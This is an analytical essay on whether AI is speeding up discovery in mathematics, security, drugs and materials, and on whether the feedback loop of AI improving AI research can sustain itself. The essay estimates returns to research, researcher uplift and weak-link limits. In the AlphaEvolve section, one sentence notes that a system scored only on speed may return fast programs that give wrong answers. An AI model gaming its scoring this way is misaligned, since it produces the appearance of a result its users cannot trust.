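A valid proof may still teach mathematicians little. In September, OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Mathematicians believed it but struggled to follow it, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the computer-checked code and the paper contained different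 arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The statement proved can also be weaker than the one announced. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics and is the subject of another famous prize problem. When the code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that it established only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes as a solution. The objection concerns which statement was proved and does not dispute the logic of the proof. In the Riemann case, Lean's maintainers checked the statement by comparing definitions.

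In mathematics, machines now find methods, carry them out and check the logic. People still choose most of the problems, decide whether a formal statement captures the question, and work out what the answer means.

### Algorithms, drugs and materials

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the highest-scoring ones. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires, according to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. AlphaEvolve also made one of the basic calculations in training DeepMind's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

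AlphaEvolve finds the method, does the work and runs the checks. People choose the problem and write the test, and writing the test can require much of the expertise. If engineers score a program only on speed, AlphaEvolve may return a fast program that gives wrong answers.

Machines do a smaller share of the work in medicine. FutureHouse, a nonprofit, applied its Robin system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma, and human researchers ran the laboratory experiments, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*. Robin did not design a new drug, and laboratory results can show only that ripasudil deserves a trial in patients with the disease.

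Insilico Medicine used AI to pick a protein to target in a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a new molecule, rentosertib, that acts on it. The company selected the molecule for development in early 2021. Four years later, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reported a twelve-week trial in 71 patients. On average, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people, so a larger trial is needed. People spent most of those four years organising and carrying out tests.

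Robots can take over some laboratory work. In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software suggests recipes for compounds that calculations predict to be stable, robots mix and heat the powders, and more software interprets X-ray measurements of the product. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The software had often misidentified known compounds with a disordered arrangement of atoms as new, ordered ones, so the automatic check was not good enough to establish what the robots had made.

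Human expertise has mattered for sorting the results even in fields where machines contribute most to the search. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which AI sped up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs and for companies that knew the field well enough to discard false leads.

### METR's count of discoveries

Individual cases can't show whether a whole field is moving faster. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered every public series of discoveries they could find in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might start to show. They were mainly interested in the total, whether or not anyone had credited AI, so the count includes unlabelled discoveries that people made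 with AI's help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Reports of security flaws rose most sharply. The table gives METR's counts for the data-transfer tool cURL, the encryption library OpenSSL, the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The annual pace is the year's total if reports continue at the same rate.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual pace relative to 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
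|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

Few of the Firefox and Microsoft reports mention AI. Finders may not have recorded its help, or people may have searched harder because they feared that attackers had AI. The additional flaws are not all trivial. In cURL, the share with the lowest severity rating fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. But the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit rose 10 percent in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number of all reported flaws rose 45 percent. Attackers may take months or years to use a flaw, so this gap could narrow.

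METR found that progress in mathematics had likely accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026) examined arXiv papers in *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers listed more authors.

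Lists of old problems are a better guide because nobody can lengthen them to make progress look faster. By August, AI had helped to resolve three entries on the lists that METR examined. One was the Jacobian conjecture, for which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample. Previously, just under two problems a year were resolved on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. There are more Erdős problems, but the site that tracks them records when it updated each entry, which may be decades after someone found the solution.

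Algorithmic progress did not clearly accelerate in the seven series METR followed, which included the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial optimisation software, and the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. AI set or helped set a few records, but none was an unusually large improvement. Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model in only one accepted change.

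This puzzled METR, since algorithms are easy to test and AI companies had announced many improvements to their own. It suggested that companies might be keeping algorithmic discoveries secret. They might also have spent far more on searching for security flaws than for better algorithms. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos model for finding and fixing such flaws. AI may also be better at some of these tasks than others, or the data may be worse in the fields that look slow.

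Two months later, one of the flat series changed sharply. The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows as the grids get larger. The textbook method has an exponent of 3, so it takes eight times as many steps when the side of the grids doubles. Six improvements since 2010, all made by people, had together lowered the best proven exponent by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six combined. In November another OpenAI manuscript argued that no method can go below 2.25, which would end the series. That result is not settled. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the computer-checked version covers only methods that never divide, and Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims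 the best possible exponent is 2.

The jump has not made computers faster, because nobody has found a practical case in which the new method beats existing ones. But it shows that a flat line is weak evidence about the next few months. METR also reached its conclusion about mathematics before the Navier–Stokes solution, the October release and the Riemann proof. Anyone repeating the count today would find a much sharper rise there.

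### Why checkable fields move first

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers are quick and inexpensive to check. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 answers, of which 90 are right. One computer checking an answer every hour would find all 90 in about six weeks. If each check is instead a two-year clinical trial that costs $10 million, testing every answer would cost $10 billion, and about nine-tenths of that would be spent on wrong answers.

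Automatic checks also help developers train the AI, because a program that marks answers can supply almost unlimited practice for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models this way, and cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

The lack of an automatic check can slow even research that needs no laboratory. In a July 2026 experiment that R&D World describes, researchers gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and persisted with dead ends, and no program could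 have checked during the work whether a question was still interesting.

Better reasoning can only partly shorten the delay from physical tests. Drug researchers have to wait for patients to recover or get worse, a new crop needs a growing season, and manufacturers have to show that a material that works by the gram can be made by the tonne. AI can reduce the number of tests by choosing better candidates. If it raises the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in two, a company needs two trials per success on average instead of ten. But each trial takes as long as before unless AI also finds an earlier sign of whether the drug works.

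Google's Co-Scientist system shows that a machine can propose a correct idea without confirming it. In two days it produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing, and the hypothesis was known to be right only because of that team's work.

The same difference biases the evidence. METR points out that fields with a single number to track usually have results that are easy to check, so the fields that are easiest to measure are also those where AI should do best. Other sciences may be changing in ways that no count shows. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others of papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that natural scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. Not all the work they cite finds narrowing. After AlphaFold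 predicted protein structures that nobody had measured, basic research on those proteins increased relative to proteins with known structures.

### Why patents are a poor guide

Patents cover many fields and go back centuries, but a US patent can't show how much a machine contributed to an invention, because the law recognises only human inventors. The federal appeals court that handles patent cases confirmed this in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), after Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole inventor on two applications.

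The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that the person had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. If a chemist conceives a molecule and uses AI to refine the details, the chemist is the inventor. If only the AI conceives it, nobody can validly patent it, which gives the company a reason to keep the molecule secret or exaggerate the chemist's part. A rise in machine invention could therefore leave patent counts unchanged or lower them. The mathematical results of 2026 would not appear in those counts, since US law does not allow patents on mathematical truths.

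### One transition or several

The evidence so far fits a series of transitions better than a single one. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no discovery by a language model. Nineteen months later, models had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the number of security flaws that people and machines find each year had multiplied. There has been no comparable change in drug development, where the best-documented machine contributions are drug candidates that still need trials.

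These transitions do have a common cause. A single OpenAI model produced the October results, which ranged from number theory to quantum physics, and companies use the same kinds of general model to find security flaws. Other fields could follow quickly if someone finds cheap and reliable ways to check their answers, such as simulations accurate enough to replace some experiments. But the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, as Understanding AI suggests.

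If fields change at different times, innovation as a whole can rise smoothly even when each field changes abruptly. Suppose ten fields each produce 100 discoveries a year, and every year one more field suddenly doubles its output. The total climbs from 1,000 to 2,000 over ten years, or about 7 percent a year on average. The rise would not be smooth if a breakthrough in one field sped up all the others, and AI research is the field most likely to have that effect.

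## Test whether the feedback sustains itself

Unlike other fields, AI research can produce discoveries that improve the researchers. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but some apply the term to any feedback and others only to feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. METR (2026) avoided the term for this reason in a July note, and asked how strong the feedback is and whether it can keep progress accelerating without outside help.

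### The threshold for acceleration

When machines do all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, the idea production function gives this growth rate for algorithmic efficiency A:

Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

On the right-hand side, only A changes over time. Doubling efficiency adds research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

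If λ is smaller than β, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If λ equals β, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips or researchers. Returns to research (r) are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates only if r is above one.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the threshold without exponents. If a system produces 20 units of output from 200 units of accumulated input and reinvests a tenth of that output, or 2 units, its inputs grow by 1 percent. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1 percent takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40. If output has reached 50 by then, growth rises to 1.25 percent, but if it has reached only 30, growth falls to 0.75 percent. In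 research, the input is all the effort that people and machines have put in so far, because today's technology builds on past work as well as present work.

Their historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people could farm more land, and some of them thought of better ways to farm. Davidson and his co-authors expect any such acceleration to end eventually, because r drops below one as a system approaches physical limits. Ord points out that passing the threshold need not send progress towards infinity.

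### Why harder ideas don't settle the question

Ideas are getting harder to find in most industries, which could make the feedback fade. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, effort was rising substantially while each researcher achieved much less. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, took more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain as it had in the early 1970s.

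This is strong evidence that β is above zero, so progress slows if research effort stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues report similar evidence from studies of software and AI algorithms. But when technology supplies its own research effort, progress fades only if β exceeds λ, and a positive β may still be smaller than λ.

For chips, an 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about twenty times, so r was roughly five. Davidson and colleagues also give a figure of about five for computing power per dollar. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, yet chip research would have passed the test easily if chips had been able to do the research. An industry whose technology improves by 1 percent a year while its research effort grows by 4 percent has an r of only a quarter and would fail.

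### Estimating r from past software

The simplest method surveyed in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. It works when both have grown at steady rates for a long time. Technology can grow steadily only if the boost from extra effort (λ times the growth of effort) exactly offsets the drag from ideas getting harder to find (β times the growth of technology). Rearranging that equality shows that r equals this ratio of growth rates.

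For software, they measured technology by how much less computing a program needs to achieve the same result. Their estimate for computer chess, based on the program Stockfish, was about 0.8, which is too low for acceleration. Three other kinds of software gave higher values:

| Software | Estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.3 to 3.1 |
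| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The whole interval lies above one only for SAT solvers. The intervals also leave out much of the uncertainty, because the estimate of r depends on whose effort the analyst counts. Suppose the number of people working on leading chess engines grew eightfold while the number working on game-playing programs of any kind doubled. Counting the larger group would give an r three times as high, because eightfold growth is three doublings. Bloom and his co-authors had to abandon a study of the price of light because they couldn't work out which research to include. Better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper.

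Missing inputs also distort the result. If chess programmers also had faster computers for testing their ideas, part of the progress came from the computers, and crediting all of it to the programmers makes r too high. Measuring technology can be as difficult as measuring effort. One estimate is that China's productivity grew by 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004, and another is that it hardly grew at all, so r for China could be almost anything from zero upwards.

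Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem. Before using a measure of research effort, an analyst should at least be able to show that technology improved faster when effort was higher. Often no available measure passed that test. This means that the historical record is too short and noisy to determine r with much precision, not that research is useless.

For AI, analysts also have to adjust the estimates in both directions. Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, which raises r. But a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, which lowers r. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden that puts r at 1.2 after such adjustments, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also cite Daniel Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which allows for the limit on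 experiments and gives 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range.

Eth and Davidson's range covers both a permanent slowdown and an explosion. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 but allows a roughly tenfold range in β. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50 percent chance of accelerating by itself once AI research is fully automated, if regulation and other human constraints don't slow it. They raise this to about 75 percent if AI also designs better chips, because they estimate r for chip technology at around four and the r values for the two loops are added together.

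### The calibration of September 2026

An r above one is enough to sustain the feedback only when machines do all the research. While people still do part of the work, doubling algorithmic efficiency less than doubles research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how strongly AI's capabilities respond to better algorithms and by how strongly research effort responds to better capabilities. If the product, or strength of the loop, is above one, progress sustains its own acceleration. In the simple model, full automation makes the two responses multiply to one, so the strength of the loop equals r.

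They set r at one because technology and effort were growing at about the same rate. A 2024 estimate had algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, and the number of staff at leading companies and the stock of AI chips were both growing about as fast.

They used 6.5 for the response of capabilities, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with the computing power used for training. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling computing power. Doubling either one then adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and tripling it adds about 7.

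These two values determine how large the third has to be. When r is one, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, which is every 4.5 points. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives a threshold of about 15 percent more research effort per point (as a continuous rate, or closer to 17 percent compounded one point at a time). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had increased its research effort by about 15 percent.

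Nobody has measured that effect directly, so the paper estimates it from the previous two years. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Fourfold growth over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.6. To reach the threshold, research effort would have needed to grow almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

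The result depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort still triples each year, 2.5-fold progress gives an r of 0.8 and a threshold of 18 percent. Tenfold progress gives an r of 2.1 and a threshold of 7 percent, which the 9 percent would exceed. But the tenfold estimate is from 2026, and research effort has probably been growing faster since companies began using coding agents heavily. Faster growth in effort would make r lower than 2.1.

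### Uplift is not total research effort

The 9 percent is more likely too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found an uplift of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that uplift is 2 to 4 percent per point.

Even a correct figure for uplift would overstate the growth in research effort, because AI research also needs a lot of computing power for experiments. An assistant that makes coding four times as fast doesn't increase the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting the growth of each input by its share of company spending, then adding the results. This works if companies divide their budgets sensibly, because an input that takes a third of the budget should then account for about a third of the response.

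In one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI makes those researchers four times as productive and affects nothing else, total effort rises by a factor of 1.6 (the cube root of four), or about 3 percent per point. The loop is then five times too weak to sustain itself, compared with less than two times when the fourfold uplift is taken at face value. The true shortfall could lie between the two, since AI may also help researchers choose better experiments and so get more from the same chips.

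### What METR's October findings change

In October 2026, a month after the calibration, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about twelvefold. Over 16 points, that uplift would put the loop at the threshold where it sustains itself.

But by then the staff were using newer models than Opus 4.8, so the uplift had built up over more than 16 points. If the gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 24 points, twelvefold growth is 11 percent per point, which is still below the threshold. Recent changes matter more than the average, though. Staff had reported half as much uplift a few months earlier, and if it doubled within fewer than 4.5 points, the growth was above the threshold. Both calculations use uplift in place of total effort and depend on Slack polls that METR regarded as very weak evidence.

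METR's own conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before doesn't settle the matter either, because a loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. Suppose r is one, the loop has a strength of one half, and new staff and chips raise research effort enough to improve algorithms by 1 percent. The better AI adds half a percent to research effort, which improves algorithms by another half a percent, and the next rounds add a quarter of a percent, an eighth and so on. The total comes to 2 percent, twice what the new staff and chips would have achieved without feedback. If the company stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow down.

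At a strength of 0.9, the same sum comes to ten times the original improvement, although it takes many rounds to build up. So while companies keep adding people and chips, progress need not change much when the loop's strength passes one. It could already be very fast just below that threshold and speed up only mildly just above it.

Redoing the calibration would require knowing how much total research effort grows with each additional ECI point, and no company has published that figure. It would also require scores for Anthropic's internal models on the same scale as the 6.5, because METR used Anthropic's own version of the index. The value of r is also out of date, and Anthropic removed its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's public report.

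Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to find the missing figure, which uses the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI for its researchers, rather than asking people how productive they feel. An older study implies that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If AI labour makes up a tenth of research spending, one more point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to total effort. For one point to add 15 percent, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending, and practically all of it at the low end of the 15 to 30 percent range.

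The paper found no public data on that share, but it seems to be rising quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing that runs AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That part can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less, but the statement doesn't show whether it is now closer to 1 percent or 50. A randomised trial would be a more direct test. A company could give some researchers the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how far their projects get.

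### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued on the economist Noah Smith's blog that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress, including superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can check the answers. He also expects AI to eventually improve itself autonomously, but doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

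Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80 percent success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were close to the average for the period. Benchmarks had suggested that models could handle much longer tasks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 percent of the time, and extrapolating from ECI scores gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length Naam found in OpenAI's records. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

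Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. His comparison is still good evidence that AI was far from replacing OpenAI's researchers in mid-2026, and that benchmark scores exaggerate how much research it can do alone. It is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback loop is, because a researcher who has to step in to help an AI every fifteen minutes may still finish twice as much work as before, and that extra work feeds back into the next model. The flat results through July are also hard to interpret, because people tend to give better models harder problems, even when the tasks would take a person equally long.

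His figure of five to ten is still plausible. If the uplift is fourfold and salaries are a third of research costs, the loop is already five times too weak to sustain itself, and a smaller uplift would make it weaker still.

Cunningham and colleagues give the best answer to Naam, although they weren't replying to him. They agree that the loop was probably below the threshold, but argue that it is getting stronger. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which didn't help researchers at all. They also cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

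An average over two years can hide such a change. Suppose the fourfold uplift over 16 points came from a rise from 1 to 1.25 over the first eight points and from 1.25 to 4 over the last eight. The overall average is still 9 percent per point, but the average for the last eight is 16 percent, about the level of the threshold. This example doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the same doubts about uplift apply. But a loop that was several times too weak on average over the past two years could be much closer to sustaining itself now.

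### Why past rates may not hold

Estimates of r can go wrong in the same way, because dividing growth rates only works while both are steady. Suppose λ and β are both one half, so r is one, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing by 20 percent a year. AI then raises the growth of effort to 60 percent. The stock of effort takes time to build up, so efficiency at first grows only slightly faster. An analyst who then divides 20 by 60 gets an r of one third and concludes that the feedback is weak, even though it is getting stronger.

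A recent burst of progress can mislead in the other direction. AI is probably better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process to a tenth of its cost lowers the total from $100 million to $55 million. Cutting it to a tenth again saves only $4.5 million more.

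Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a perfect version could only double the speed. The feedback loop may sustain itself while AI is making gains like these, but it would weaken again as the gains ran out, unless AI had by then begun to speed up the other parts of training.

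## Account for the research tasks that only people can do

Machines can't yet do some of the tasks involved in building an AI model, such as deciding which of fifty promising ideas deserves a large training run. Economists call a necessary task that improves slowly a weak link, because it limits total output however much the other tasks improve. A forecaster has to estimate how much these tasks slow the rest of research and how soon machines will take them over.

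### How much one task can hold back the rest

The economist Michael Kremer based his model of weak links on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the lesson that the hardest part to replace sets the speed of any complicated process.

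Research tasks can substitute for one another to some extent. For example, a laboratory that is short of good ideas for experiments can run more mediocre ones instead. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily tasks can be substituted. If one task becomes one percent more expensive relative to another, σ is the percentage by which a company reduces its use of that task relative to the other. When σ is zero, the company needs the tasks in fixed proportions, so extra work on one is useless without extra work on the others. When σ is one or more, enough work on some tasks can make up for any shortage in the others.

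Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, coding and judgement, and σ is 0.5. Total output is the harmonic mean of the two, 2/(1/c + 1/j), where c is the amount of coding and j the amount of judgement. With one unit of each, output is 1. If machines supply unlimited coding, 1/c falls to zero and output rises to 2, but it can't rise further unless j increases. If the people who used to write code switch to judgement, j doubles and output reaches 4.

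The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. With unlimited machine labour, a fixed number of researchers and a share α of tasks automated, total research effort can rise at most by a factor of

(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, derives this ceiling for AI research in a paper whose main results come later in this section.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling when σ is near 0 | Ceiling when σ is 0.5 |
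|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Thomas Kwa calculated that if coding takes half the week, making it instant can at most double the number of projects. This is the case in the top row with σ near zero. He next tried a Cobb-Douglas formula, which has a σ of one and no such ceiling. These figures are for effort, not discoveries. If λ is one half, a hundredfold rise in effort produces new ideas only ten times as fast.

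### When the last tasks cause a jump

Most of the rise in the ceiling comes when the last few tasks are automated. With σ at 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks raises the ceiling from 1 to 4, while going from 98 percent to 99 percent raises it from 2,500 to 10,000. Someone tracking only the share of tasks that machines do would hardly notice the second change.

Whether research also jumps from one year to the next depends on how quickly machines take over the last tasks. Suppose they take over a tenth of the original tasks every year. The ceiling is 4 after five years, 25 after eight and 100 after nine, and it disappears in the tenth. But if they take over half of the *remaining* tasks every year, the ceiling quadruples annually from the start, and no single year stands out. So a late jump requires machines to take over the hardest tasks about as fast as the easy ones. That could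 happen if a single new model learned many of them at once, but not if each remaining task turned out to be a separate problem.

### Why steady automation can mean steady growth

The second pattern is the one that Aghion, Jones and Jones studied most closely, in their model where automation concentrates the same people on ever fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, Aghion and colleagues find that each researcher's effective contribution eventually grows at θ/(1−σ) a year. When researchers don't duplicate one another's work, technology then grows at

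(θ/(1−σ) + n)/β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If θ is 2 percent, σ is 0.5, n is 2 percent and β is 3, technology grows at 2 percent a year. Without automation, it would grow at two thirds of a percent. Automation is then responsible for most of the progress, but growth speeds up only if θ rises. Doubling θ to 4 percent, for instance, raises growth to 3.3 percent.

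This may have happened in the United States, where income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, computers and the internet. Charles Jones, who helped develop the model, suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI could be the next such invention. He considers this view pessimistic but possible.

The model also gives a reason to believe that σ is below one. Aghion and colleagues point out that if σ were above one, research would not require people, and accumulating machines would have been enough to produce explosive growth without further automation. No such growth has occurred. If σ were exactly one, output could become infinite by a finite date even with people still doing some of the tasks.

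It also matters whether machines improve by taking on new tasks or by getting better at old ones. *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Benjamin Jones and Liu, 2022) separates the two. In its model, the share of national income that goes to machines equals the share of tasks machines do, divided by an index of how productive the machines are. Machines that do 60 percent of tasks with an index of 2 earn 30 percent of income. If their productivity doubles while the list of tasks stays the same, their share falls to 15 percent. The next doubling then matters less to the economy than the last, so faster chips have a diminishing effect unless computers also keep taking on new tasks.

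### What automation contributed after 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford tried to measure how much of past growth came from each source. They needed the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. So they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

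Handing a task to a machine brings no immediate gain in these accounts, because a company switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, because machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. If businesses had stopped handing over new tasks in 1950, and machines had gone on improving only at what they already did, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity (the output that extra equipment and labour can't explain) up to 2023 would have been lost. Stopping in 1987 would have eliminated only 20 percent of productivity growth in the computer industry.

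The 87 percent figure is fragile. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 instead of Jones and Tonetti's preferred 0.3, and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage nearly disappears, falling from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti considered having research assistants do the count but decided it would be too large an undertaking. They plan to repeat the exercise many times with refined instructions, which will test ChatGPT's consistency but not its accuracy.

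The choice of σ has better support. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour average 0.3 in one review of the literature and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in two recent studies. Those estimates include the effect of companies automating new tasks as prices change, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. The history of computing also suggests a low elasticity. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen.

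A σ this low limits how much even infinite progress in one area can raise output. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and with σ at 0.3, making everything software does infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which earns about a third of national income, would raise output by about 19 percent. These figures assume that displaced workers stay idle. In the example of coding and judgement, moving the coders to judgement doubled the gain, so the effects would be larger if people could change jobs.

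### Why the simulated acceleration is slow

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more ideas. One version of the simulation continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, which have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

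Under the first setting, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. Under the second, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones showed newer results in which the fast case, now named "Moore's Law everywhere", reaches 13 percent growth.

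A single number, which they call Φ, explains most of the difference. It measures the strength of the feedback across the whole economy, and growth explodes without any help from population growth if Φ is above one. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

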